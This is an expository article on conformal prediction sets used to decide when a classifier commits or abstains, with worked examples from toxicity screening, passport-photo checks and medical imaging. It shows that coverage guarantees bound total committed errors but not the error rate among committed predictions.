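# Commit or Abstain: Decisions from Conformal Prediction Sets and Their Trade-off between Error and Workload

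## What are prediction sets, and what is abstention?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a classifier's answer into a set of labels instead of a single label. The user picks a probability in advance, say 90%, and the method builds the sets so that they contain the true label at least that often. People can use these sets to divide work with a model. They accept the model's answer when the set contains exactly one label and review the other cases themselves.

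Toxicity screening is a typical case. A laboratory has thousands of molecules, too many to check by hand, and a model that estimates how likely each one is to be toxic. The laboratory accepts the model's answer in clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a chemist. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) reports figures for one assay from Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests. Per 1,000 molecules, a conformal classifier gave a single label to 768 and both labels, "toxic" and "non-toxic", to the other 232. Of the 768 single labels, 81 were wrong. If the laboratory passed only the molecules with both labels to a chemist, the chemist would have 232 to check, and nobody would review the 81 errors.

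### Building a prediction set

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It starts from a trained model, which then stays fixed. Any model works if it outputs a probability p(y|x) for each label y, given the features x of a case. The method also needs a calibration set of n labelled cases kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest a moderate number, such as 500. The procedure is as follows.

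1. For each calibration case, compute the nonconformity score of its true label, 1 − p(y|x). The score is high when the model gave the true label a low probability.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold τ, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up. The number α is the share of sets that may miss the true label, so 1 − α is the coverage target.
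4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and keep each label whose score is at most τ.

The labels that remain form the prediction set. A label remains if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 − τ.

This is easy to do by hand with 19 calibration cases and α = 0.10. Say the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.81. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.62. With τ = 0.62, a label needs a probability of at least 0.38 to get into the set. Three new molecules might come out like this:

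| Molecule | p(toxic) | Score of "toxic" | Score of "non-toxic" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | {toxic} |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | {toxic, non-toxic} |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | {non-toxic} |

Molecules A and C get singletons (sets with one label), and molecule B gets a doublet (a set with two). A set can also be empty. If the user relaxes α to 0.25, k drops to 15 and τ to 0.42, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.58. Neither of molecule B's labels reaches 0.58, so its set becomes empty.

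The procedure works for any number of classes. With K classes, a set can hold from zero to K labels. The choice of score matters more when K is greater than two. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the score 1 − p(y|x) gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy groups too often. Their alternative score for a label is the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to that one.

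### Why the guarantee holds

Coverage is the share of cases whose true label is in the prediction set. For a new case with features X and true label Y, and a prediction set C(X), split conformal prediction guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The example with 19 scores is enough to show the proof. If we knew a new molecule's true label, we could compute its score and add it to the other 19. If the new molecule is the same sort of case as the calibration molecules and no scores are tied, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the sorted list. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it lands in one of the first 18 places. This has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α because of the rounding up in step 3.

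The same count explains the n + 1 in the formula for k, because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. It also shows that, without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with 500 calibration cases it exceeds the target by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If k is larger than n, there are too few calibration cases. With n = 19 and α = 0.04, for example, k is 20 but there are only 19 scores. The threshold is then infinite and every set contains every label, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the laboratory.

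Because the argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are less informative. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise, where each set is a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the true one at the target rate.

The guarantee holds on average over new cases and over the calibration sets one might have drawn, so the coverage of one particular calibrated classifier can be somewhat above or below the target. The guarantee also doesn't apply to molecule B individually, or to any particular kind of molecule, because the inequality would still hold if all the misses fell in one group.

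The 20 places are equally likely if we assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed library of molecules, even though they are not independent, because each draw changes what is left in the library.

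The training data can be quite different from the calibration cases and the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the calibration cases and the new case only need to be exchangeable given the training data. A laboratory can therefore use a model that somebody else trained on older compounds, provided it calibrates on molecules from the stream it will screen. It can't calibrate on the training molecules, because the model will probably have fitted them too closely, which would make their scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

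Exchangeability also fails when the stream changes after calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a disease classifier calibrated on half infants and half adults, then used on a population with 5% infants. Weighting the calibration cases appropriately can restore the guarantee if only the proportions of different kinds of case have changed and the size of the change is known. People running a screening programme will rarely know that much when they move on to a new family of compounds. Zwart calls this kind of drift the most serious practical limitation of the approach.

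### One threshold for everything, or one per class

The procedure above uses pooled calibration, which puts all calibration scores into one list and applies one threshold to every label. Coverage then holds on average over the classes, but it can be much lower for a rare class. Suppose 15% of molecules are toxic, about the share in Zwart's assay. If a classifier's prediction sets contain the true label for 96% of the non-toxic molecules and only 56% of the toxic ones, its overall coverage is 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.15 × 0.56 = 0.90. This meets a 90% target even though the sets omit the true label for 44% of the toxic molecules, which the screen is meant to find.

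Class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian, deals with this by sorting the calibration scores of each class separately and taking a threshold from each list. The true class of a new molecule is unknown, so the method tries the labels in turn. It compares the score of "toxic" with the threshold from the toxic calibration molecules, and the score of "non-toxic" with the threshold from the non-toxic ones. The rank argument then applies within each class, and the guarantee becomes

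P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

The user can also choose a different α for each class, for instance a stricter one for toxic molecules. (Angelopoulos and colleagues use "Mondrian" more broadly, for any division of cases into groups by features, label or both. Here it always means a division by label.)

Class-conditional calibration needs more data because each class must have enough calibration cases of its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues put the minimum at roughly 1/α per class. If a class has fewer, its label goes into every prediction set. The formula for k requires 9 calibration cases per class for α = 0.10 and 99 for α = 0.01. If 15% of molecules are toxic, a laboratory would need about 660 calibration molecules to expect 99 toxic ones. With a thousand classes, even α = 0.10 requires 9,000 calibration cases, and more if they aren't spread evenly across the classes. Class-conditional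 calibration is therefore usually feasible with two classes but often isn't with many.

### Abstention

The idea that a classifier may decline to answer is much older than conformal prediction. It comes from machines for reading printed characters, which had to cope with worn type and noisy sensors. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the task as a problem in statistical decision theory, with the aim of minimising either the expected cost of the system's decisions or the error rate for a given rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work on abstention to this paper and to Chow's 1970 paper on how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

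Under Chow's rule, a classifier commits to the most probable label if its probability is at least a threshold t, and abstains otherwise. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of λ. Acting on a label with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so review is better when p is below t = 1 − λ. If the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from an error, t is 0.9. The rule is the same for any number of classes.

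*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This resembles class-conditional calibration, but the thresholds are chosen to improve the error–reject trade-off and carry no coverage guarantee.

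Raising t sends more cases to review and, if the model's probabilities are any good, lowers the error rate among the cases that remain. The error–reject curve plots this error rate against the share of cases sent to review, for every value of t. *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) studied such curves for systems that read handwritten digits, using the classifications and confidence values that more than 25 organisations had submitted to a conference on reading census forms.

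*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes abstaining on cases where the classes overlap (ambiguity rejection) from abstaining on cases unlike the training data (novelty rejection). Chow's rule depends only on the largest probability. It abstains on an ambiguous molecule if the model spreads its probability over both labels, but it doesn't abstain on an entirely new type of molecule if the model gives one label a high probability.

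Research on abstention, also called selective classification or selective prediction, uses "coverage" to mean the share of cases that the model answers. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, for example, compares methods by their accuracy–coverage curves in this sense. In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of cases whose prediction set contains the true label. A conformal classifier that always returns every label therefore has 100% conformal coverage, but if it commits only when the set has one label, it never answers and its coverage in the selective-classification sense is zero. From here on, coverage always has the conformal meaning, and the share of answered cases is the commit rate.

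### Two ways to count the errors

Two measures of error among committed cases are also easy to confuse. The committed error mass is the share of *all* cases that the rule commits to a wrong label. The committed error rate is the share of *committed* cases given a wrong label, which equals the committed error mass divided by the commit rate.

In Zwart's assay, a rule that commits when the prediction set has exactly one label and abstains otherwise would commit on 768 of every 1,000 molecules. Its workload, the share of cases it sends to review, is 23.2%. Of the 768 committed labels, 81 would be wrong, so the rule's committed error mass is 81/1,000, or 8.1%, and its committed error rate is 81/768, or 10.5%.

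Now imagine a more cautious rule that commits on only 400 molecules and gets 40 of them wrong. Its committed error mass is 4%, about half as large, but its committed error rate is 40/400, or 10%, which is hardly any better. The laboratory would make half as many mistakes, but mostly because it used the model's labels half as often, so a chemist would have little more reason to trust any one of those labels than before. A rule that never commits has an error mass of zero. The mass is therefore the right figure for planning for the total number of mistakes, and the rate is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a committed label.

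Both figures combine the two kinds of mistake. Of the 81 wrong labels in Zwart's assay, 70 were on non-toxic molecules labelled toxic, and 11 were on toxic molecules labelled non-toxic. A laboratory that discards whatever it labels toxic would lose the 70 as candidates and send the 11 on to the next stage of development.

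## How does a prediction set become a decision?

The rule used so far, which commits if the set contains exactly one label and abstains otherwise, is the commit-on-singletons rule. With two classes there are four possible sets. If label 0 stands for "non-toxic" and label 1 for "toxic", the rule for the toxicity screen is:

| Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|
| {0} | Commit to "non-toxic" |
| {1} | Commit to "toxic" |
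| {0, 1} | Abstain |
| Empty | Abstain |

Abstaining usually means asking a person, but not always. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) apply the rule to passport photographs, where a doublet or an empty set means retaking the picture. Zwart uses different terms, reserving "abstention" for empty sets and calling a doublet a "hedge".

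One argument for the rule is to assume that the set contains the true label and choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) describes this approach. If the set is {toxic}, labelling the molecule toxic is correct under that assumption. If the set is a doublet, either label could be wrong, so review is the better choice as long as it is less bad than an error. The argument doesn't cover empty sets, which have no worst outcome. The paper handles them with a special convention that gives an action with an empty set the highest possible utility. In the toxicity screen, all three actions would share the same empty set and tie, so the decision to review those molecules needs another justification.

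### Two cutoffs on one probability

With two classes the model's probabilities sum to one, so a single number, p = p(1|x), fixes the prediction set. The score of "toxic" is 1 − p and the score of "non-toxic" is p. Under class-conditional calibration, with thresholds τ0 and τ1, this gives two conditions:

- "non-toxic" is in the set if p ≤ τ0;
- "toxic" is in the set if p ≥ 1 − τ1.

A doublet needs both conditions to hold, so p must lie between 1 − τ1 and τ0, which is possible only if τ0 + τ1 is at least 1. An empty set needs both to fail, so p must lie above τ0 and below 1 − τ1, which is possible only if τ0 + τ1 is less than 1. Zwart derives this boundary and describes the case τ0 + τ1 = 1, where every set is a singleton (except for a tie at p = τ0). The conformal classifier then becomes an ordinary one that answers "toxic" above τ0 and "non-toxic" below it, so its coverage equals its accuracy.

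Two pairs of thresholds, one on each side of the boundary, show how little this changes the decisions:

| p(toxic) | Set if τ0 = 0.40, τ1 = 0.75 | Set if τ0 = 0.25, τ1 = 0.60 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | {non-toxic} | {non-toxic} | Commit to "non-toxic" |
| Between 0.25 and 0.40 | {non-toxic, toxic} | Empty | Abstain |
| Above 0.40 | {toxic} | {toxic} | Commit to "toxic" |

The actions are the same for every molecule, ignoring those that fall exactly on a cutoff. The rule always commits to "non-toxic" when p is below the smaller of τ0 and 1 − τ1, commits to "toxic" when p is above the larger, and abstains in between.

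Zwart points out that replacing (τ0, τ1) with (1 − τ1, 1 − τ0) turns doublets into empty sets without changing any decision. Coverage falls, however, because a doublet always contains the true label and an empty set never does. In Zwart's assay, all 232 abstentions per 1,000 molecules were doublets and 81 committed labels were wrong, so coverage was 91.9%. Swapping the thresholds would leave the 768 committed labels and 81 errors unchanged but reduce coverage to 68.7%.

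When doublets occur, the cutoff for committing to each label depends on the other label's threshold. The cutoff for "non-toxic" is 1 − τ1, which comes from the calibration scores of the *toxic* molecules, because the rule can commit to "non-toxic" only once "toxic" is excluded from the set. A laboratory that wants more "non-toxic" answers therefore has to relax the target for toxic molecules. When empty sets occur instead, each label's cutoff depends on its own threshold, and the cutoff for "non-toxic" is τ0.

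Pooled calibration uses one threshold q for both labels, so the cutoffs are q and 1 − q, at equal distances from 0.5. The rule therefore commits when the larger of the two probabilities passes t = max(q, 1 − q), which is Chow's rule, as Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova observe. In the earlier example with 19 calibration scores, α = 0.10 gave q = 0.62, so t is 0.62, and α = 0.25 gave q = 0.42, so t is 0.58. Here conformal prediction adds a way to choose t from a coverage target, whereas Chow chose it from the costs of errors and reviews. Whether that choice gives better results is an empirical question.

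Class-conditional calibration can give an asymmetric band, even one with both cutoffs on the same side of 0.5. With cutoffs of 0.25 and 0.40, a molecule with p = 0.45 gets the label "toxic" although its predicted probability of being non-toxic is higher, at 0.55. Chow's rule never assigns the less likely label, but doing so can be what the laboratory wants if toxic molecules are rare and the model tends to give them low probabilities.

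### What an empty set means

Some researchers treat the two kinds of abstention as different warnings. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give doublets and empty sets separate rejection symbols. They call a doublet an ambiguity rejection, because both labels are plausible, and an empty set a novelty rejection, because neither is. In their applied paper *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) also interpret an empty set as a sign of atypical or out-of-distribution features. They use the score 1 − p(y|x) with class-conditional thresholds.

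This interpretation fails for scores that sum to one. Doublets and empty sets both occur in the middle band of p, and which of them appears depends only on whether τ0 + τ1 is above or below 1. Molecule B in the first worked example had p = 0.55. Its set contained both labels at α = 0.10 and neither at α = 0.25, although the molecule was equally novel at both levels. Conversely, an entirely new kind of molecule gets a singleton if the model is confident about it, so it escapes review, as it would under Chow's rule.

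With pooled calibration, empty sets can appear when the model's accuracy on the calibration cases exceeds the coverage target, and doublets can appear when it falls short (rounding aside). More exactly, empty sets are possible when q is below 0.5, which happens when the model gives the true label a probability above 0.5 in at least k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ calibration cases. The model in the example was right on 16 of its 19 calibration molecules. A 90% target required 18, so it produced doublets, while a 75% target required 15 and produced empty sets.

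Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) take a similar view in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. They attribute empty sets mainly to a low coverage target and well-separated classes, though they list anomalies as another possible source in practice. They treat an empty region as a hint that the user could reasonably ask for more coverage.

The results on passport photographs fit this explanation. The classifiers in that study were wrong on 4.9% of decisions when they had to answer every time, so their accuracy was above the 90% target. Under pooled calibration, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova found 6.4% empty sets and only 1.0% doublets. Both kinds appear because the figures combine 14 photo requirements, each with its own threshold. At the other extreme, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*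 (2026) reports 72.7% doublets, 27.3% singletons and no empty sets at about 90% coverage. One would expect this if electrical recordings of the uterus separate preterm from full-term pregnancies poorly. The absence of empty sets doesn't mean that none of the recordings were unusual.

The novelty interpretation can work if the score measures how well a case fits each class separately, so that a case can fit both classes or neither. One experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues uses such a score, the distance to the nearest example with the label in question. A molecule far from every known toxic and non-toxic molecule has two high scores and gets an empty set, while a molecule close to both kinds gets a doublet. Their other two experiments use random forests, whose class probabilities sum to one, so the interpretation has no basis there if the score is 1 − p(y|x).

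*Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) bases its scores on an estimate of p(x|y), the probability density of the features within a class. Its classifier returns the empty set over most of the feature space, because most of that space is unlike any class. *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection* (2022) similarly gives each class its own acceptance region and treats a case outside all of them as an outlier. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) tests this kind of method by including cases from classes absent in training and counting how often the algorithm abstains on them.

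Even with these scores, an empty set is weak evidence of novelty. At α = 0.10, about a tenth of the ordinary cases in each class fall outside that class's region, and if the classes are far apart, they won't fall inside another region. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming molecules are of a new kind. About 99 of the other 990 would get empty sets, so at most about one in eleven empty sets would come from a new kind of molecule.

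Some users may prefer not to have empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to remove them. One is to fill each empty set with the answer of an ordinary classifier. The other is to lower the probability required for each label step by step until no empty sets remain, while adding as little ambiguity as possible. With two classes and scores that sum to one, both methods replace the abstention band with a single cutoff. The laboratory would then send no molecules to the chemist, so it should use either method only if it is satisfied with the model's accuracy on the molecules in the band.

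### More than two classes

With two classes, the largest probability determines the other, but with three or more, the commit-on-singletons rule depends on the two largest probabilities. Under pooled calibration, the set includes each label whose probability is at least 1 − q. It is therefore a singleton exactly when the largest probability reaches 1 − q and the second-largest does not, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) state in *From Debate to Decision*.

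Suppose a model sorts molecules into three solubility classes and calibration gives q = 0.60, so that a label needs at least 0.40.

| Molecule | Insoluble | Moderate | Soluble | Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | {insoluble} | Commit |
| E | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | {insoluble, moderate} | Abstain |
| F | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty | Abstain |

The conformal rule commits on molecule D and sends molecule E to review, which no version of Chow's rule would do. D's top probability is 0.50 and E's is 0.58, so any threshold low enough to commit on D also commits on E. If the probabilities are right, Chow's rule also ranks the two molecules better, because committing on D is wrong 50% of the time and committing on E only 42%.

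Sadinle and colleagues prove that the score 1 − p(y|x) is optimal for average set size when the true probabilities are known. Small sets help a person who has to choose from them, but minimising their average size isn't the same as minimising errors among the singletons.

The two rules agree again when q is below 0.5. Every label in a set has a probability of at least 1 − q and the probabilities sum to one, so a set can hold at most 1/(1 − q) labels, rounded down. This limit is two when q = 0.60. When q is below 0.5 the limit is one, so every set is a singleton or empty, and the rule is Chow's rule with t = 1 − q.

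Wang and colleagues provide examples of both situations. They had three language models debate multiple-choice questions with ten options, averaged the models' stated probabilities, and calibrated separately for each subject. After the last round of debate, with a 90% target, q for mathematics was 0.126, which capped each set at one label. The average set size was 0.98, so about 2% of the sets were empty. Their policy treats empty sets as anomalies, but the 90% target was easy to meet here because the models had agreed on the right answer to 631 of the 676 test questions, or 93%.

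In law, a 95% target gave a q of 0.997, so any answer with a probability of at least 0.3% stayed in the set, and the average set held 6.91 of the ten options. The system could not commit to an answer with a probability of 95% if another had 1%. Although it acted as soon as any round of debate produced a singleton, it committed on only 6.2% of law questions, compared with 98.2% in mathematics.

With three classes, the same threshold can also produce both doublets and empty sets. Under pooled calibration with K classes, empty sets are possible if 1 − q is above 1/K, and sets with several labels are possible if 1 − q is at most 1/2. These ranges don't overlap for K = 2, but they do for K = 3, which is why molecule E can get a doublet and molecule F an empty set. The model is least able to choose between the classes for F, so here too the empty set indicates ambiguity.

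The same thing happens under class-conditional calibration. In an example from Sadinle and colleagues with three overlapping normal distributions, 80% coverage per class produces a region of empty sets. At 90%, this region is smaller and an ambiguous region appears beside it. At 95%, the empty region is gone and the ambiguous region is larger.

A problem with more than two classes can be reduced to two. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest a separate model for each class against all the others, although the user then needs a rule for cases that two models each assign to their own class. Zwart trains a model on the three solubility classes but merges "moderate" and "soluble" before building the sets, which makes sense if the laboratory would treat both kinds of molecule the same way. Merging turns a molecule split evenly between "moderate" and "soluble" from an ambiguous case into a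 clear one.

An abstention can also be more useful when there are many classes. In a two-class problem, a doublet contains both toxic and non-toxic, so it rules out neither. A set with two of ten classes excludes eight, and Wang and colleagues pass the remaining candidates to the reviewer.

### Committing on some sets only

The thresholds divide the cases into regions, one for each possible prediction set. The user chooses which regions trigger an action and abstains in the others, so they do not have to commit on every singleton. Zwart treats this choice as a separate step that needs no recalibration.

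In Zwart's assay, the set was {non-toxic} for 592 of every 1,000 molecules and {toxic} for 176. Of the 592, 11 were actually toxic, and 70 of the 176 were actually non-toxic. Without changing the model or the thresholds, a laboratory could commit on {non-toxic} alone and give everything else to the chemist. The chemist's workload would rise from 232 molecules to 408, the number of unreviewed errors would fall from 81 to 11, and the committed error rate would fall from 10.5% to 1.9%.

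*Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) considers rules of this type for any number of classes. The user names the classes worth reporting, and the procedure gives a label only if it is one of them. Naming every class gives ordinary classification with abstention, while naming just one gives a detector for that class. With calibration data from all the other classes, the detector can test for novelty directly, so novelty doesn't have to be inferred from an empty set.

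A decision can also depend on several prediction sets. For passport photographs, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova build one set for each of 14 requirements, such as open eyes or a uniform background. They reject a photo if any set is {violation}, accept it if all 14 are {compliant}, and otherwise ask for a new one. Even if each requirement independently gave {compliant} for 90% of good photos, the rule would accept only 23% of them. In their test, the rule accepted none of the 69 photos that met all the requirements, but these photos all showed a head too large for the frame, and the researchers had left photos of that type out of training and calibration.

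## Does coverage limit the error rate on committed cases?

Coverage limits committed errors as a share of all cases (the committed error mass), but not as a share of committed cases (the committed error rate). When the commit-on-singletons rule commits to a wrong label, the prediction set contains only that label and so misses the true one. Such misses make up at most a share α of all cases. With a 90% target, a laboratory that screens 1,000 molecules should expect no more than 100 unreviewed errors, however poor its model is.

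The committed error rate also depends on the number of committed cases, which the coverage target doesn't fix. 100 errors are 12.5% of the committed cases if the rule commits on 800 molecules, but 50% if it commits on only 200. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) notes the same limit on its own guarantee, for a system that may decline to give a usable report. The guarantee bounds the probability that the system reports and fails, not the probability of failure given a report.

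### Where the misses go

With two classes, the committed error rate follows from the misses and the set sizes. A doublet never misses, an empty set always does, and a singleton misses when its label is wrong. Therefore

P(miss) = P(empty) + P(singleton) × committed error rate.

If the probability of a miss is exactly α, this rearranges to

committed error rate = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove this identity for conformal predictors that break ties at random and learn each case's true label before the next case arrives, because these miss with probability exactly α. For any other fixed two-class rule, the identity holds with the rule's actual miss rate in place of α. For the first toxicity assay, it gives the same 10.5% as a direct count. Swapping the thresholds doesn't change this result, because the additional misses are all empty sets, which are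 subtracted in the numerator.

The committed error rate therefore exceeds α whenever empty sets make up less than a fraction α of abstentions. The rate is α/P(singleton), which is above α, if all abstentions are doublets, and it is below α if they are all empty sets.

Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2023) warn in *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* that singletons are almost certain to be wrong more often than α. That is true when doublets dominate, but their experiments include an exception. With random forests on ten two-class datasets and a 90% coverage target, the sets missed the true label about 10% of the time, as they should. On the German credit data, the average set held 1.562 labels. The forest was right only 66% of the time, far below the target, so empty sets should not have occurred. That implies about 56% doublets and 44% singletons, and about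 23% of the singletons must have been wrong. Coverage was practically the same on a dataset of chess endgames, but there the forest was right 98.5% of the time and the average set held 0.901 labels. At least 9.9% of the sets must have been empty, which accounts for nearly all the misses and leaves an error rate of well under 1% among the singletons.

With more than two classes, a set can hold several labels and still miss the true one. Those misses also count towards α, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the committed error rate. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 molecules into three solubility classes and 100 sets miss the true class: 10 are empty, 50 hold two wrong labels, and 40 are wrong singletons. If 500 sets are singletons, the formula gives (100 − 10)/500, or 18%, but the true rate is 40/500, or 8%. Without labelled cases, nobody can tell how the misses divide between singletons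 and larger sets.

### Estimating the rate without labels

A user can count singletons and empty sets without knowing any true labels. For n new cases with e empty sets and s singletons, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues estimate the two-class committed error rate as

(nα − e)/s.

If a laboratory screens 2,000 molecules at α = 0.08 and gets 10 empty sets and 1,500 singletons, it expects 160 misses. Ten of these are the empty sets, so about 150 of the singletons, or 10%, should be wrong.

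Other researchers had used a formula of this kind before, including Linusson and colleagues in 2016 and Bortolussi and colleagues in 2019. Both groups applied it to split conformal prediction, where it is only approximately right, because the chance selection of calibration cases can leave one calibrated rule with a miss rate above α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues correct for this by calibrating at a stricter level,

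α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2h),

where h is the number of calibration cases and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss rate is then at most α, and the committed error rate is at most (α − P(empty))/P(singleton), using the set frequencies of the stricter rule. (Their paper prints α′ in the numerator, but the argument supports only α.) The correction is expensive for small samples. With 500 calibration cases, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, α′ is about 0.045, so the laboratory has to calibrate for 95.5% coverage in order to rely on 90%.

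The estimate uses the target number of misses instead of a measured count. If the molecules change after calibration and coverage drops to 80%, the laboratory will still put nα into the formula and get a figure that is too low. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found the estimate noisy at large α, probably because there were many empty sets and few singletons. Dividing by a small s magnifies any difference between the target and the actual miss rate.

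This method can't give a separate estimate for each true class, since that would require counting the empty sets and singletons among, say, the truly toxic molecules. Separate estimates are easier for groups that the user can see. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the example of predicting Alzheimer's disease with separate calibration for men and women, or for age groups. A clinic can count the sets in each group and apply the formula.

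### 94% coverage with 38% of commitments wrong

The difference between mass and rate can be very large. NR-AR, another Tox21 assay, tests for activity at the androgen receptor, and few of its compounds are active. Zwart calibrated a classifier for it class by class, with a target of 90% coverage in each class and a safety margin for small samples, then measured the finished rule on separate labelled data. The counts per 1,000 molecules and the percentages below are derived from the rates in Zwart's audit table.

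| Prediction set | Truly inactive | Truly active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {inactive} | 73 | 1 | 74 |
| {active} | 60 | 28 | 88 |
| {inactive, active} | 818 | 20 | 838 |
| Total | 951 | 49 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 93.9%, since there are no empty sets and the only misses are the 61 wrong singletons. But the rule commits on only 162 molecules, so 38% of its commitments are wrong. Almost all of these errors are among the 88 molecules labelled "active", of which 60 (68%) are inactive, while only 1 of the 74 labelled "inactive" is active. Zwart's 95% prediction interval for the number of wrong "active" labels in a future batch of the same size is 45 to 77, so this result is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

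The label-free estimate would have given the laboratory a warning, but it was too high. With α = 0.10 and 162 singletons, the estimate is 100/162, or 62%. The actual error rate was lower, at 38%, because the safety margin and the particular sample kept misses down to 6.1%. At this commit rate, each percentage point change in the miss rate changes the estimate by about six points.

Class-conditional calibration worked as intended here. The sets contained the true label for 93.7% of the inactive molecules and about 98% of the active ones. The trouble is that this kind of coverage starts from the true class, which the chemist doesn't know. The chemist sees the label "active" and wants to know how many molecules with that label are in fact inactive. Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

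P(inactive | {active}) = P({active} | inactive) × P(inactive) / P({active}).

The coverage target limits only the first factor on the right. For NR-AR this factor is 60/951, or 6.3%, which is within the 10% allowed. But inactive molecules outnumber active ones by about 19 to 1, so the 60 inactive molecules labeled "active" are more than twice as many as the 28 active molecules that receive the right singleton. If half of all molecules were active and the classifier performed the same on each class, coverage in each class would not change, but only about 10% of the "active" labels would be wrong.

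Johansson and colleagues avoid this mismatch by grouping calibration cases according to the *predicted* label, which lets them estimate the share of "active" labels that are correct. This is one of several methods that directly target the error rate on committed cases.

The 88 molecules could still be useful to a laboratory looking for active compounds. About 32% of them are active, compared with 4.9% of the whole collection, so they make a reasonable shortlist for further testing. Being among the 88 would be a poor reason to discard a compound as hazardous without that testing.

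### The objection from medical imaging

Some medical studies have kept only the singletons to raise a classifier's accuracy. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025, first published in 2023), Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker call this an incorrect use of conformal prediction, because the method neither controls the accuracy of singletons nor guarantees that they are more accurate than other predictions. Singletons often are more accurate in practice, but Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's own confidence, which a user could apply directly.

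They give two ways in which a two-class classifier could reach 90% coverage:

| | Correct singletons | Wrong singletons | Doublets | Share of singletons wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly commits | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Mostly abstains | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Coverage is 90% in both rows, but the singletons in the lower row are worse than useless. The last column is derived from the others.

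Mehrtens and colleagues trained five neural networks on each of two datasets. HAM10K contains images of seven skin conditions, and the networks classified 78% of them correctly. CAMELYON17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without tumour, and the networks classified 98% of those correctly. For each network, the researchers drew ten random calibration samples, each with 500 images for HAM10K or 1,000 for CAMELYON17. They built the prediction sets by adding up class probabilities.

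Overall coverage was close to the target on both datasets. On the skin images, though, it varied considerably with set size, and singletons contained the true label more often than the target required. This is consistent with the NR-AR result because, with seven classes, larger sets can also miss the true label. Coverage also varied by condition, exceeding the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and falling below it for every other condition, including melanoma. When the researchers merged the seven conditions into "benign" and "malignant", the distinction that matters most for treatment, most predictions at high coverage included both and so gave doctors little guidance.

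In the skin results, singletons do well without a guarantee, so those results don't demonstrate the harm the paper warns about. The NR-AR results do, because the singletons there had an error rate of 38%. Labelling every molecule "inactive" without using a model would give an error rate of only 4.9%, or 49 errors per 1,000. This isn't a sensible way to run a screen, since it would find no active compounds, but the comparison confirms that selecting singletons can lower accuracy.

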